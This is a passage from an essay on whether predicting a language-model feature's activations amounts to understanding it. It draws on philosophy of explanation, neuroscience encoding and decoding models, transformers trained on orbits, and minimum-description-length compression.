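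Descriptions of features face the same objection. "Snow and skiing" is intelligible and fits the strongest firings of Oikarinen and Weng's image neuron, but it leaves out the dogs that the neuron also responds to. The criterion is useful for explaining what a black box lacks, but less useful for distinguishing a true description from a plausible one.

### An oracle that still needs questions

The physicist David Deutsch used an imagined oracle to argue against instrumentalism, the view that a theory is only a tool for making predictions. In *The Theory of Everything*, the first chapter of a book from the 1990s, he imagines that an extraterrestrial scientist gives us a device that predicts the outcome of any possible experiment. To use it to build a spaceship, we would have to give it a design. If it predicts that the ship will explode on take-off, the prediction doesn't show how to prevent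 this, and nobody can improve the design without some idea of how the ship was supposed to work. The oracle replaces experiments, but people still need theories as much as before.

Deutsch remarks that such an oracle already exists: the physical world, where we can find the result of any experiment by running it. For features, running the network is even more convenient, and it gives the exact activation of any feature on any text. The language model that scores 0.9 is a worse oracle and usually takes more compute. If correct predictions amounted to understanding, researchers would have understood every feature before they wrote any descriptions. A simulator's predictions can therefore matter only as evidence about something else, such as whether the description it was given captures the pattern.

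Deutsch's spaceship argument looks weaker when each prediction takes little compute. A program could write a million variants of a passage, run the simulator on each, and keep those predicted to leave the unnamed feature inactive. That would solve a design problem without any theory. Deutsch could answer that there are far too many possible designs to search without a theory to narrow them down, which is truer of spaceships than of short texts. But whoever ran the search would still not know why the chosen variants worked, or whether the next one would work.

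Deutsch concedes that a pure oracle for weather forecasts might be almost as good as a theory, but strictly only if its forecasts were complete and perfect. Real forecasts aren't, so people need the reasons behind them. For example, wind from a nearby area of high pressure calls for fewer precautions than wind from a distant hurricane. Predictions with a correlation of 0.9 are imperfect too. They leave 19% of the variation in the activations unaccounted for, and without an explanation nobody can say in advance where the errors will occur. The errors might be scattered at random or all come from one kind of text. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) similarly warns that scientists who can't follow the theories AI systems may produce won't know when those theories fail.

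In a later paper, Deutsch (2016) goes further, claiming that "strictly explanationless predictions cannot exist". To be testable, a theory must at least explain why a particular experiment would test it, which means explaining which other factors could have produced the result. Chen's work on fuzzing supports this. The scores looked like a test of the descriptions until Chen worked out how the program had cut and marked the passages. Anyone who says that the unnamed feature's 0.9 is a real success already relies on an explanation of this kind, although it explains the test rather than the feature.

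### Correct explanations, and more of them

Michael Strevens holds that a person understands why something happens if and only if they grasp a correct explanation of it. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, quotes Strevens's slogan, "No understanding without explanation". The word "correct" excludes explanations that are intelligible but false. Someone who knows the old theory of phlogiston well enough to apply it to any fire understands the theory, but not why wood burns.

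Under Strevens's definition, nobody understands why the unnamed feature fires, because nobody has an explanation of it. Raising the correlation from 0.9 to 0.99 would not change that. The definition may seem too strict, since understanding comes in degrees, as do correlation scores. Several philosophers have tried to describe the degrees of understanding by starting with the highest.

Hubert and Malfatti compare two such attempts. Christoph Kelp holds that someone has maximal understanding of a phenomenon if they know everything about it and how all of it connects. A student who can explain a cannonball's fall both by Newton's law of gravitation and by the conservation of energy understands it better once she sees that the second can be derived from the first. Kareem Khalifa calls understanding ideal when nobody could understand the matter better. At the lower end, a person has minimal understanding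 of why $P$ if they believe an approximately true explanation of $P$. In between, other things being equal, one person understands better than another if they grasp more of the explanations and of the links between them.

On Khalifa's scale, understanding of the unnamed feature is at zero, below even minimal understanding. A researcher who has found one true cause of another feature's firing, but missed three more, understands that feature better, although her description may score badly. A higher score therefore does not always mean more understanding. Kelp's scale is more lenient because it counts knowledge of any sort, including where the feature fired in a thousand passages, but that knowledge lacks nearly all the connections.

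Wei puts the difference between knowing why and understanding why into logical notation. Write $t : \varphi$ for "$t$ explains $\varphi$" and $\mathsf{K}_i$ for "person $i$ knows that". In the earlier logics that Wei builds on, knowing why has the form

$$\exists t\; \mathsf{K}_i\,(t : \varphi)$$

whereas understanding why needs an explanation of the explanation as well:

$$\exists t_1 \exists t_2\; \mathsf{K}_i\,\bigl(t_2 : (t_1 : \varphi)\bigr)$$

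A child who hears from an adult that faulty wiring caused a fire satisfies the first formula but not the second, because the child can't say how wiring starts fires. Wei's own system treats knowing why as minimal understanding and adds further levels for scientists. Similarly, a researcher who learns that brackets activate a feature that responds to digits inside them knows the cause but not how it produces the activation. She understands more once she finds out how earlier layers detect brackets and pass the result on.

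Hubert and Malfatti propose five conditions for ideal understanding: accurate representation, intelligibility, sufficient truth, reasonable endorsement, and fit with what the person already believes. They argue that making novel predictions is not a reasonable condition, even for ideal understanding. If they are right, prediction is not enough for understanding, and even the highest degree of understanding does not require it.

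### Understanding as an ability

Ten years after the oracle argument, de Regt (2015) himself made a good case for the opposite view in *Scientific understanding*. He identified understanding a phenomenon with the ability to use a theory to predict how the phenomenon will behave. He argues that scientists often gain understanding from models they know to be unrealistic or even fictional. If understanding required truth, nobody would have any in many practical cases, and perhaps in all of them. So he treats understanding as a skill that requires an intelligible theory, but not necessarily a true one.

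This definition concerns a person's skill in using a theory, so it doesn't fit the unnamed feature as easily as it seems to. Someone who asks an oracle for predictions doesn't exercise that skill. De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009) had already stressed that understanding always involves a subject. We can say that a theory explains a phenomenon without mentioning anyone, but understanding has to belong to somebody. In the case of the unnamed feature, if anyone has the skill, it is the language model, and whether a language model can understand is a separate question.

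A second argument for looking at abilities is that people misjudge their own understanding. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and the ratings fell after people tried to explain how the devices worked. In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), Petri Ylikoski argues that understanding consists of knowing what depends on what, and that it shows in the correct inferences a person can draw. Following Wittgenstein, he denies that it is a sensation or an experience. This is a point in favour of simulation scores, which don't depend on how much insight a reader feels.

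In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward argues that an explanation lets people say what would have happened if things had been different. They can work out how one quantity would change if someone changed another and left everything else alone. This account handles the old counterexamples. Shortening the flagpole shortens the shadow, but lengthening the shadow with a lamp doesn't change the pole. Holding the barometer's needle in place doesn't stop the storm. Jaakko Kuorikoski and Ylikoski apply the idea to understanding, arguing that people understand a phenomenon to the extent that they can draw correct what-if inferences about it from knowledge of how things depend on each other.

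A language model can predict a feature's activations well in ordinary text and still be wrong about what the feature depends on. Suppose the unnamed feature fires, always equally strongly, whenever pattern A occurs, while the language model predicts firing whenever pattern B occurs. In 10,000 tokens of ordinary text, each pattern occurs on 100 tokens, and both occur together on 90. The correlation between predicted and actual activations is then about 0.90. If an experimenter edits passages so that there are equal numbers of tokens with both patterns, with A only, with B only and with neither, the correlation falls to zero.

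If the predictions were still accurate after the text was edited, then on Woodward's account researchers could draw a stronger conclusion than they usually draw from a score. The words of a text cause the activations. A description that correctly specifies how changing the words changes the activation therefore identifies a cause of the firing, and counts as a modest explanation, even though it leaves out everything between the input and the feature.

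Daniel Dennett gave predictive success even more weight. His main example in *Real Patterns* (1991) is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule. Some clusters of cells, called gliders, travel diagonally across the grid. Someone who sees gliders can predict a great deal without applying the rule to a single cell, though with occasional mistakes. Dennett holds that the pattern is real because it allows this shortcut. By that reasoning, the unnamed feature's firings form a real pattern, since the language model could hardly reach 0.9 otherwise, and the lack of a name reflects a limit of our vocabulary. This gives researchers good reason to think that there is something to understand, but they can have that reason without understanding it.

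Dennett also did not think that perfect prediction reveals everything. In *True Believers* (1981), he imagined Martians who can calculate the movement of every particle in a stockbroker's body, and so foresee exactly how his fingers will move as he orders 500 shares. But unless they also see that he could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and that the market would have reacted the same way, they miss a pattern that any human observer would notice. Running the network to obtain a feature's activation is the same kind of prediction, since it calculates each step without identifying a broader pattern.

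Others have argued that understanding doesn't always require an explanation, without equating it with prediction. The philosopher Peter Lipton identified understanding with the benefits that explanations usually bring, such as knowledge of causes or of what must be true, and argued that people can get these benefits in other ways. For example, Galileo asked what would happen if someone tied a light stone to a heavy one. If heavier bodies fell faster, the pair should fall faster than the heavy stone because it weighs more, but also slower because the light stone holds it back. The contradiction shows that speed can't depend on weight, and people who follow the argument understand something about falling without learning what makes bodies fall.

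Finnur Dellsén's account is more useful for features. He argues that understanding a phenomenon means grasping a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of its dependence relations, which include what it depends on, what depends on it and what makes no difference to it. Researchers could build part of such a model for the unnamed feature without naming it, by deleting one word at a time and recording which deletions change the activation. They might learn that the activation depends on the verb's tense and the previous sentence, but not on names or numbers. They couldn't learn any of this from a list of predicted activations alone. Knowing it would give them some understanding of the feature, though not in Strevens's sense unless those facts add up to an explanation.

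### A table with all the answers

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) poses a problem for anyone who defines understanding by correct answers. Block was criticizing the Turing test, which counts a machine as intelligent if it can converse like a person. He imagined programmers writing down every sensible typed conversation of up to an hour. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line from it. Block concluded that this machine would pass the test but have "the intelligence of a toaster".

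The same trick works for features. Imagine a table that lists every possible 64-token passage along with the unnamed feature's activations. It scores 1 on every draw from every source. It also gives the right values for edited passages, since those are in the table too. A second table can list the activations when an earlier neuron is switched off, and more tables can cover other changes to the network. Someone with these tables could answer every what-if question about the feature without knowing what it responds to.

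One reply is that such a lookup table couldn't exist. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about $10^{301}$ passages of 64 tokens, and the observable universe contains only around $10^{80}$ atoms. A system that fits into a computer and still answers such a wide range of questions must be using some structure in the material. Stuart Shieber built a defence of the Turing test on this point. Block had already replied that what makes something intelligent can't depend on how much storage the universe happens to have. Both points seem right. Wide predictive success is good evidence that the predictor isn't merely looking things up, because the table would be too large, but such success may not be all that understanding consists of.

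The evidence is also weaker for simple features, because a small table can predict their activations. For the features that Heap and colleagues found in random networks, a table with a single entry such as "Stark" would predict very well. And the argument shows only that the language model must have picked up some structure, not that anyone who reads its predictions understands that structure.

Supporters of the ability view can also reply that the table's owner lacks the required ability. She looks answers up and infers nothing, whereas Kuorikoski and Ylikoski require inferences from knowledge of dependence, and de Regt requires the skilled use of a theory. Daniel Wilkenfeld, who ties understanding to compression, could add that no representation of the feature is less compact than the table. Block said that any intelligence in the machine's conversation was that of its programmers. This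 reply works, but it makes understanding depend on how a person arrives at the answers as well as on whether they are correct, which was de Regt and Dieks's complaint about the oracle.

### Familiar text and what-if questions

The two sides are closer than they seem. Apart from strict instrumentalists, none of these philosophers would accept success on familiar cases as enough for understanding. The barometer, the Babylonian tables, and a simulator that tracks pattern B all succeed on familiar cases. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) links even de Regt's intelligibility to manipulating a model and predicting how its target would behave in situations that haven't occurred.

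For a feature, the wider questions concern either the text or the network. The sources of prediction discussed so far can answer them to different degrees:

| Source of the prediction | New text of a familiar kind | Text edited to separate patterns that usually go together | The same text in an altered network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that scores 0.9 | mostly right | unknown until someone tries it | no answer, since it has only seen the original network's activations |
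| A description that names the right trigger | roughly right | roughly right | no answer |
| Running the network | exact | exact | exact, if someone runs the altered version |
| A person who knows the mechanism | roughly right | roughly right | roughly right |

Running the network gives the best answers however wide the range of questions, but being able to run it isn't enough to understand a feature. We therefore still need to ask how the answers come about. A person who knows the mechanism gives less exact answers, but she can give many of them without calculating and can explain why they hold.

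A person who meets one of the two requirements usually meets the other. Someone who can work out unaided how a feature would respond to all sorts of changes will nearly always have a correct explanation of it, or most of one, and Strevens and Kuorikoski would both say she understands it. One requirement can be met without the other when a machine does the predicting and people only read the results. Claus Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* combines the main accounts of understanding into a few general conditions and finds that deep networks, used as scientific models, typically don't meet them, though they can contribute to understanding in other senses.

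Given the evidence in the example, neither side would say that researchers understand the unnamed feature, because the 0.9 comes entirely from text of a familiar kind. The two sides would begin to disagree if the predictions also succeeded on edited passages. Woodward and Dellsén could then credit researchers with some understanding, provided the researchers had learned from the edits what the firing depends on, but Strevens would still ask for the explanation.

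## What has neuroscience learned from models that predict neurons?

Neuroscientists already have models that predict well on kinds of input they weren't trained on. One model, trained on how cells in the retina respond to random flicker, predicted fairly well how the same cells respond to films of real scenes. People disagree about whether this has helped anyone understand the cells better. For most of the time neuroscientists have been predicting single neurons, they had little reason to ask, because the models that predicted best were also easy to understand.

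### Encoding models

An encoding model is a function $f$ that gives a neuron's response, usually the number of electrical pulses (spikes) it fires per second, from something outside the brain:

$$\text{response} = f(\text{stimulus}) \quad\text{or}\quad \text{response} = f(\text{intended movement})$$

Early models of vision built $f$ from the neuron's receptive field, the part of the visual scene that affects it. Light in some places excites the neuron and light in others inhibits it. If $x_i$ is the brightness at point $i$ and $w_i$ is a positive or negative weight, the response is

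$$r = g\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i\Big)$$

where $g$ turns the sum into a firing rate, for instance by replacing negative sums with zero. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 at the centre and −0.25 at each of four points around it. A dot of brightness 8 on the centre gives a sum of 8, while even light of brightness 8 over all five points gives 0. Anyone can see from the weights that this neuron responds to contrast and ignores even lighting.

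A description of a network's feature, together with a simulator, does the same job. It takes a text and returns an activation.

Many neuroscientists regard the brain as an information processor. On that view, $f$ both summarises the data and is what the neuron computes. Chirimuuta points to *Spikes*, an influential 1990s book by Fred Rieke and colleagues, which defined "understanding the neural code" as being able to read a series of spikes as information about the world. Neuroscientists also had explanations for why neurons compute the early functions and not others. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so a neuron that ignores uniform light spikes mainly where something changes, and uses fewer spikes overall. They call this an efficient coding explanation.

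### Reading movements from motor cortex

Chirimuuta's first case comes from brain-machine interfaces. Surgeons implant electrodes in a patient's motor cortex, and a program called a decoder estimates the intended movement from the recorded spikes and moves a cursor or robotic arm to match. The decoder runs an encoding model backwards, from the neural response to the movement.

Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner's population vector algorithm of 1986 assumes that each neuron $i$ has a preferred direction $\theta_i$ and fires less the further the intended direction $\theta$ is from it:

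$$r_i = b_i + m_i\cos(\theta - \theta_i)$$

Here $b_i$ is the neuron's baseline rate and $m_i$ is how far the rate can rise above it. To decode a movement, the program draws an arrow $\mathbf{p}_i$ in each neuron's preferred direction, weights it by how far the neuron is above its baseline, and adds up the arrows:

$$\hat{\mathbf{v}} = \sum_i (r_i - b_i)\,\mathbf{p}_i$$

If a neuron whose preferred direction is down fires 10 spikes per second above its baseline, and one whose preferred direction is left fires 4 above, the cursor moves about 22° to the left of straight down.

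Both of the algorithm's main assumptions are false. Typical neurons in motor cortex don't follow a cosine, and their preferred directions aren't spread evenly. The uneven spread biases the sum towards the directions that more neurons prefer. In live use this bias does little harm, because people can see the cursor drift and correct for it. Versions of this simple linear scheme were used for nearly three decades.

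In 2006, Wu and colleagues introduced decoders that use a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking something through noisy measurements. It first works out the movement $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_t$ to expect from the moment before, then corrects it with the recorded firing rates $\mathbf{y}_t$:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_t = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_t + K_t\,(\mathbf{y}_t - H\bar{\mathbf{x}}_t)$$

$H$ is a linear encoding model, so $H\bar{\mathbf{x}}_t$ is the firing it predicts for the expected movement. $K_t$ sets how much weight the recordings get, and is small when they are noisy. This makes the cursor less jittery, and a user can still say what each term means.

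In 2012, Sussillo and colleagues instead trained a recurrent neural network, a network with feedback loops, to turn recorded activity into movements, without assuming anything about what the neurons represent. Users reached their targets faster than with a Kalman filter, and a later version coped better with day-to-day changes in the neurons because it could learn from months of recordings. But the network's builders can't say, even roughly, how the firing rates relate to the velocity of the intended movement, whereas the relationship used by the population vector can be stated in one sentence.

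### Predicting responses to pictures

Models of vision went the same way. The weighted sums predicted responses to dots and bars of light fairly well but failed on photographs. A second generation added a few interactions between neurons. In Heeger's normalization model of 1992, for instance, a neuron's own drive $E_i$ competes with the drive of the neurons around it:

$$R_i = \frac{E_i^2}{\sigma^2 + \sum_j E_j^2}$$

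The constant $\sigma$ sets how strong a stimulus must be before the competition matters. One can still see from the formula that adding a second pattern that excites the neighbours but not neuron $i$ lowers the response. These models also did poorly on natural images.

McIntosh and colleagues had more success in 2016 with a convolutional network, the type behind the advances in image recognition. They trained it on recordings of retinal cells responding to 25 minutes of film, which showed either real scenes or white noise like the snow on an untuned television. The network trained on noise predicted responses to real scenes fairly well, which earlier models hadn't managed. In 2019, Cadena and colleagues' networks also beat the best second-generation models at predicting neurons in the primary visual cortex.

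Researchers can use such a network to answer what-if questions about new pictures, so it seems to meet Woodward's condition for an explanation. Chirimuuta leaves open whether it does, because Woodward may also require a theory to state how the response depends on the picture, and the network only outputs responses.

### Does accuracy cost understanding?

Chirimuuta concludes from these two cases that accuracy and understanding trade off. The early models were intelligible partly because people could draw them as wiring diagrams, which suggested what to look for in the brain. They also contained explicit assumptions about the neural code and were mostly linear, so a larger input gave a proportionally larger output. Researchers had written the function themselves, whereas a trained network's function is hard to read from its weights. The network's wiring doesn't help, because researchers in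 these studies didn't intend it to represent the brain's wiring.

She thinks better tools for analysing networks won't remove the trade-off. Even if someone wrote out the trained network's function as an equation, it would be nonlinear and have far more terms than the old models, and a neuroscientist couldn't tell by looking at it what changing one term would do. What the neurons compute is complicated, so an accurate model has to be too. She limits the claim to models of what neurons compute, but expects the same trade-off wherever a system is highly nonlinear and researchers want predictions outside the laboratory. Features of language models seem to fit this description, since researchers want accounts of them that hold for any text a user might type.

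If she is right, the less accurate models gave neuroscientists the most understanding. Chirimuuta accepts this, agreeing with de Regt that understanding doesn't have to consist of true beliefs. A model that copied the brain in every respect would be as hard to follow as the brain, so people need models that leave some things out and distort others. She notes that researchers kept using the population vector after experiments had contradicted its assumptions.

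Continued use isn't strong evidence for this view, though, because a decoder that moves the cursor well enough is worth keeping even if it teaches no one about motor cortex. Someone who thinks that understanding requires truth can also say that the population vector helps because part of it is true: many broadly tuned neurons jointly encode the direction of a movement. The cosine and the even spread would then be convenient errors added to a correct idea. This second reading is safer for descriptions of features, because it leads us to check which part of a description is true.

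Crook and Kästner (2023), in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, accept that accurate models are usually harder to understand, but deny that scientists therefore understand the brain less. They argue that a model is only a means to understanding the brain, and that a person may learn more about the brain from a complex model they partly understand than from a simple one they fully understand.

In Crook and Kästner's example, five factors produce some behaviour. Bob predicts it by adding up two of them, and understands his model perfectly. Alice has a model with all five, but she estimates $0.8x_1 + 0.9x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$ in her head, sometimes mixes up the multipliers and always forgets the fifth factor. If the full formula adds $0.1x_5$ and every factor is 10, the right answer is 27. Bob predicts 20, and Alice predicts 26 when she remembers the multipliers correctly. Crook and Kästner conclude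 that Alice understands the behaviour better.

The example works because Alice has most of a formula. She knows which factors matter and roughly how much, which is more than a list of predictions would give her. Someone who runs Sussillo's network has no such formula, so they are worse off than Alice and perhaps worse off than Bob. Crook and Kästner recognize this and distinguish two reasons why a network is hard to understand. Training doesn't produce an explanation, and the explanation may be complicated. They think researchers can overcome the first difficulty by taking the trained network apart, and can accept the second.

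Their evidence comes from interpretability research. Cammarata and colleagues studied the part of InceptionV1, an image classifier, that detects curves. That part has more than 50,000 parameters, but the team found that they carry out an algorithm simple enough to describe in a few English sentences, and rebuilt the part by hand. Later, Willeke and colleagues computed the images that most excite individual neurons in V4, a visual area of the macaque brain. They found groups of neurons for eye-like shapes, fur, grids and curves, noticed that these closely resembled units in InceptionV1, and proposed using such networks to find ideas for experiments on monkeys.

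So resolving the trade-off in neuroscience depends on whether interpretability works. Researchers can use an artificial network to understand neurons if they understand the network's units, but if they can only predict when those units fire, they have replaced one prediction problem with another. The curve detectors are encouraging because Cammarata's team read the algorithm from the weights and tested it by rebuilding it, instead of relying on prediction alone.

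Researchers can also learn from networks without examining their internal parts. Kozachkov and colleagues trained recurrent networks to hold items in memory, some with a mechanism that briefly changes the strength of connections and some without it. Both kinds coped with distractions, but those with the mechanism got worse more gradually when connections were lost, and their activity looked more like that of the prefrontal cortex. The team learned something about the mechanism by comparing the two kinds that they couldn't have learned from one successful network. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) argue more generally that a single model that predicts brain activity well puts little constraint on theory, and that progress requires testing many models against each other. Similarly, a description's score of 0.6 means more if the researchers also tested several rival descriptions and these did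 much worse.

### Prediction as a goal of its own

Some neuroscientists don't regard the loss of understanding as a failure. Gessell, in *(Behind The Stage of) Prediction and Topological Models in Neuroscience*, recalls a 2016 lunch where Jack Gallant, known for reconstructing images from brain scans, told students that he didn't care about explaining. Chirimuuta cites a 2019 paper by Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo as proposing that neuroscientists count the ability to predict and control the brain as understanding. She objects that this only changes the meaning of "understanding".

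We can value prediction without redefining understanding. *The Predictive Turn in Neuroscience* (Weiskopf, 2022) treats predictive models as technological devices that help people make decisions. Such a model is good if it is adequate for its purpose, which depends on the research question and the social setting in which people use the model. A decoder for a paralysed patient is adequate if it moves the arm reliably, even if it leaves much about motor cortex unexplained. By this standard, whether a simulation score is good enough depends on how the description will be used. A description that scores 0.4 may be adequate for searching through a hundred thousand features for those worth a closer look, but inadequate for predicting how one of them will activate on a new kind of text.

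*Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, a recent essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, acknowledges that if predictions lead to treatments for seizures, the public that pays for the research may not mind that nobody understands them. But it argues that understanding involves compression. Hodgkin and Huxley described the nerve impulse with four variables, few enough for a person to run the model in their head and apply its ideas to other problems. A network with millions of parameters need not be so compact. The essay cites an experiment on planets as evidence that something is lost.

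### Orbits without gravity

In physics, we can check whether a model that predicts well has found the principle behind its data, because we already know the principle. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated planets moving under Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of network used for language models, to predict their positions. Its predictions were accurate even for solar systems that weren't in its training data.

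The team then trained it a little further on a new task, giving the gravitational force on a planet at each point of its orbit. They provided only a few examples because a learner has to fill in the rest somehow, and how it does so indicates what it has already learned. A learner that had been predicting orbits by way of forces should have found the task easy. By Newton's law, the force between two bodies of mass $m_1$ and $m_2$ at distance $r$ is

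$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The forces the transformer predicted were badly wrong. When the team searched for a formula that fitted them, they got a nonsensical one, and it differed from one sample of solar systems to another. They concluded that the transformer had learned a collection of rules of thumb, each of which worked for some of the data.

They found a related pattern in networks trained on the board game Othello. Here they gave board positions arbitrary labels, trained a network on a few of them, and measured two things on new sequences of moves:

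$$\text{R-IB} = P(\text{same label} \mid \text{same board}), \qquad \text{D-IB} = 1 - P(\text{same label} \mid \text{different boards})$$

A network that keeps track of the board should do well on both. Instead, the networks tended to group boards by which next moves were legal, the distinction their training task immediately required. Two quite different boards can allow the same moves, and the difference between them doesn't matter for predicting the next legal move.

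The failure on orbits may be due more to one design than to transformers in general. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the bins unrelated numbers at the start of training. The network had to learn from the data which bins were neighbours, but learned this only roughly. Without accurate distances, it couldn't have computed a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as plain numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

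After that, the outcome depended on how much of the past the network could use. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the earlier positions and continued the curve, much as Kepler did. When the team allowed it only the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of forces. Newton's laws need no more than that, because over a short step $\Delta t$ the next position follows from the last two:

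$$\mathbf{r}(t+\Delta t) \approx 2\,\mathbf{r}(t) - \mathbf{r}(t-\Delta t) - \frac{GM\,\mathbf{r}(t)}{\lVert \mathbf{r}(t)\rVert^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

Here $\mathbf{r}$ is the planet's position relative to the sun and $M$ is the sun's mass. Together, the two studies show that a network can predict orbits using rules of thumb, ellipses or forces, and that good predictions alone don't reveal which it uses. Similarly, good predictions of a feature's activations don't reveal how a simulator makes them.

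### What changes when every part is open to inspection

Neuroscientists record from a small fraction of a brain's neurons, through noisy electrodes, and a neuron responds somewhat differently each time to the same stimulus, so some of the error in any encoding model is unavoidable. An artificial network gives the same activation for the same text every time, apart from rounding, so noise in the feature can't explain why a description fails to predict an activation. Researchers can also read every weight, set any activation to any value, and rerun the same passage as often as they like.

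Gao and Ganguli argued in 2015 that this doesn't settle the matter. In a passage Chirimuuta quotes, they say that researchers know all the connections of an artificial network, the behaviour of every neuron in it, its learning rule and all its training data, yet "a meaningful understanding of how these networks work still eludes us". They judge understanding by the same test as de Regt. A simulation fails that test, however exact it is, if researchers must run it before they can say anything about its results.

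In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the tools of neuroscience to a simulated MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. They recorded the state of every transistor while the chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. When they disabled transistors one at a time, they found some whose loss stopped one game but not the other two. The chip has no part devoted to any one game, only general circuits that different games use differently, so it would be a mistake to call some of these "Donkey Kong transistors". The activity of some transistors also varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, like a visual neuron's, though no transistor's function is to represent brightness. The methods found real regularities, but these didn't lead to the account an engineer would give, in terms of registers, arithmetic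 and a cycle of instructions.

The brightness result is the more worrying one for network features. The description "fires when the pixel is bright" would predict such a transistor's activity and score well as long as the game was running.

The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes neuroscience and machine learning as exchanging goals, with neuroscientists turning to prediction while interpretability researchers look for causes. Much like Woodward's account, the essay treats a causal explanation as a prediction that still holds after someone intervenes. Researchers have to change parts of a system to find out which predictions still hold, and in an artificial network they can change any part.

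Researchers can't change every combination of parts. The essay cites proofs that fully explaining a network's circuits may, in the worst case, take a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Twenty neurons have about a million subsets to switch off, and the 6,400 neurons in one layer of GPT-2 XL have $2^{6400}$, a number with more than 1,900 digits. Real networks may be far more orderly than the worst case, as the curve detectors were, but researchers still need some idea of what a unit does before they can choose which interventions to try.

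Chirimuuta's trade-off also takes a different form in interpretability. Neuroscientists had to choose between a simple function and an accurate one because they started with neither. Interpretability researchers already have the accurate function, the network itself. They lack a version short enough for a person to use, and they have to decide how much accuracy to give up for it.

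## Does a short description show that the feature is understood?

A description has to be short for people to use it, and shortness seems to be evidence of understanding. Most sequences of numbers have no pattern, so they can only be written out in full. If a short text lets someone reproduce a long record, whoever wrote the text must have found a regularity in the record. Information theory makes this idea exact by measuring both a description and its mistakes in bits. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely.

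### Counting the bits

Suppose a feature fires on 100 of 10,000 tokens, and a researcher wants to record which ones. Without a description, she has to single out one of all the possible sets of 100 tokens, which takes

$$\log_2 \binom{10000}{100} \approx 803 \text{ bits}$$

Now suppose she has the description "in citations". Five bits are enough for each letter or space, so its 12 characters take 60 bits. The description picks out 110 tokens, and the feature fires on 90 of them, which gives a simulation score of about 0.86. To recover the full record, she also needs to know which 20 of the 110 tokens were false alarms, and which 10 of the other 9,890 tokens the description missed:

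$$60 + \log_2\binom{110}{20} + \log_2\binom{9890}{10} \approx 60 + 72 + 111 = 243 \text{ bits}$$

Both totals leave out the few bits needed to state each group's size. The description saves about 560 bits, which would be almost impossible if it were unrelated to the feature.

The general rule is the minimum description length principle (MDL). As *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) puts it, a learner should choose the hypothesis $H$ that minimises

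$$|H| + |D:H|$$

where $|H|$ is the length of the hypothesis and $|D:H|$ is the length of the data for someone who already has the hypothesis. A list of all 100 positions needs no corrections, but the list itself takes 803 bits. The description "words" takes only 25 bits, but leaves nearly all the work to the corrections.

### Understanding as compression

Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, uses this principle to define understanding. One person understands something better than another if she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate representation. He got the idea from teaching logic. Just before an exam, his students can sometimes recite more facts than he can, including derivations of 20 or 30 steps, but he can rebuild the derivations from a few rules and strategies. By this definition, someone who knows that the feature fires in citations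 understands it better than someone who has memorised 100 positions. *A Theory of Machine Understanding via the Minimum Description Length Principle* (2025) drops the reference to people and claims that "to understand is to compress".

Zip files pose a problem for these definitions. A zip program replaces repeated strings in a record of activations with short codes, but neither the program nor the file's owner understands the feature. Wilkenfeld discusses a similar case, in which someone shortens a proof by spotting a run of similar symbols and memorizes the rest. He replies that compression counts only if it would help an actual person reconstruct the information. For the same reason, he says that someone who only knows which button starts a prediction program doesn't understand much.

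In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say that a reader should be able to retrieve and use one part of an explanation without unpacking all of it. They call this property local decodability, and zip files usually lack it. Anyone can apply the description "in citations" to a single token, but a person can't use a few bytes from the middle of a zip file. This reply is convincing, but it means that to measure understanding we have to ask who can use a description and for what, as well as count its bits.

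Wilkenfeld considers 22 data points scattered around a quadratic curve. A polynomial of degree ten fits all of them closely, and it takes fewer bits than the quadratic together with a list of 22 errors. He also concedes that someone who remembers the polynomial understands those 22 points better, though the quadratic gives a better understanding of the world beyond them. The 10,000 tokens are also only a sample, so a description can compress them very well and still be wrong about what the feature responds to.

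### Correlates and background knowledge

Suppose the feature really responds to digits inside brackets, as the citation neuron discussed earlier might. The description "digits in []" also has 12 characters. If it also picks out 110 tokens, 90 of them correctly, its total is 243 bits as well. The count can't distinguish the trigger from the correlate, because it depends only on the length of the description and the number of mistakes. Collecting more text of the same kind doesn't help, since both descriptions save bits at the same rate.

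The length of a description also depends on what its reader already knows. For example, a feature might fire on the Finnish names of the chemical elements. A language model can turn "chemical elements in Finnish" into 118 words, but most people would need the list itself, which takes roughly 5,000 bits, far more than the 803 bits needed to record the firings directly. So a description can compress the firings very well for a simulator but be useless to a person trying to learn from it.

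MDL theorists reply that the choice of language matters little once there is enough data. The list adds to the description's length only once, and if it then saves 620 bits in every 10,000 tokens, the savings make up for that length after about 80,000 tokens. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) finds the same kind of crossover among candidate predictors, as the one with the shortest total description changes when the dataset grows. But this reply assumes a reader with unlimited memory, and the eventual savings don't help a person who can't remember the 118 Finnish words on the list.

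### Two rival descriptions

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a set of "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation $E$ more likely to be true. Four of them bear on the choice between "in citations" and "digits in". Let $x_T$ be the data that someone used to find the explanation, $x_I$ data that became available later, and $B$ the reader's background knowledge. Accuracy, fruitfulness and conciseness are then

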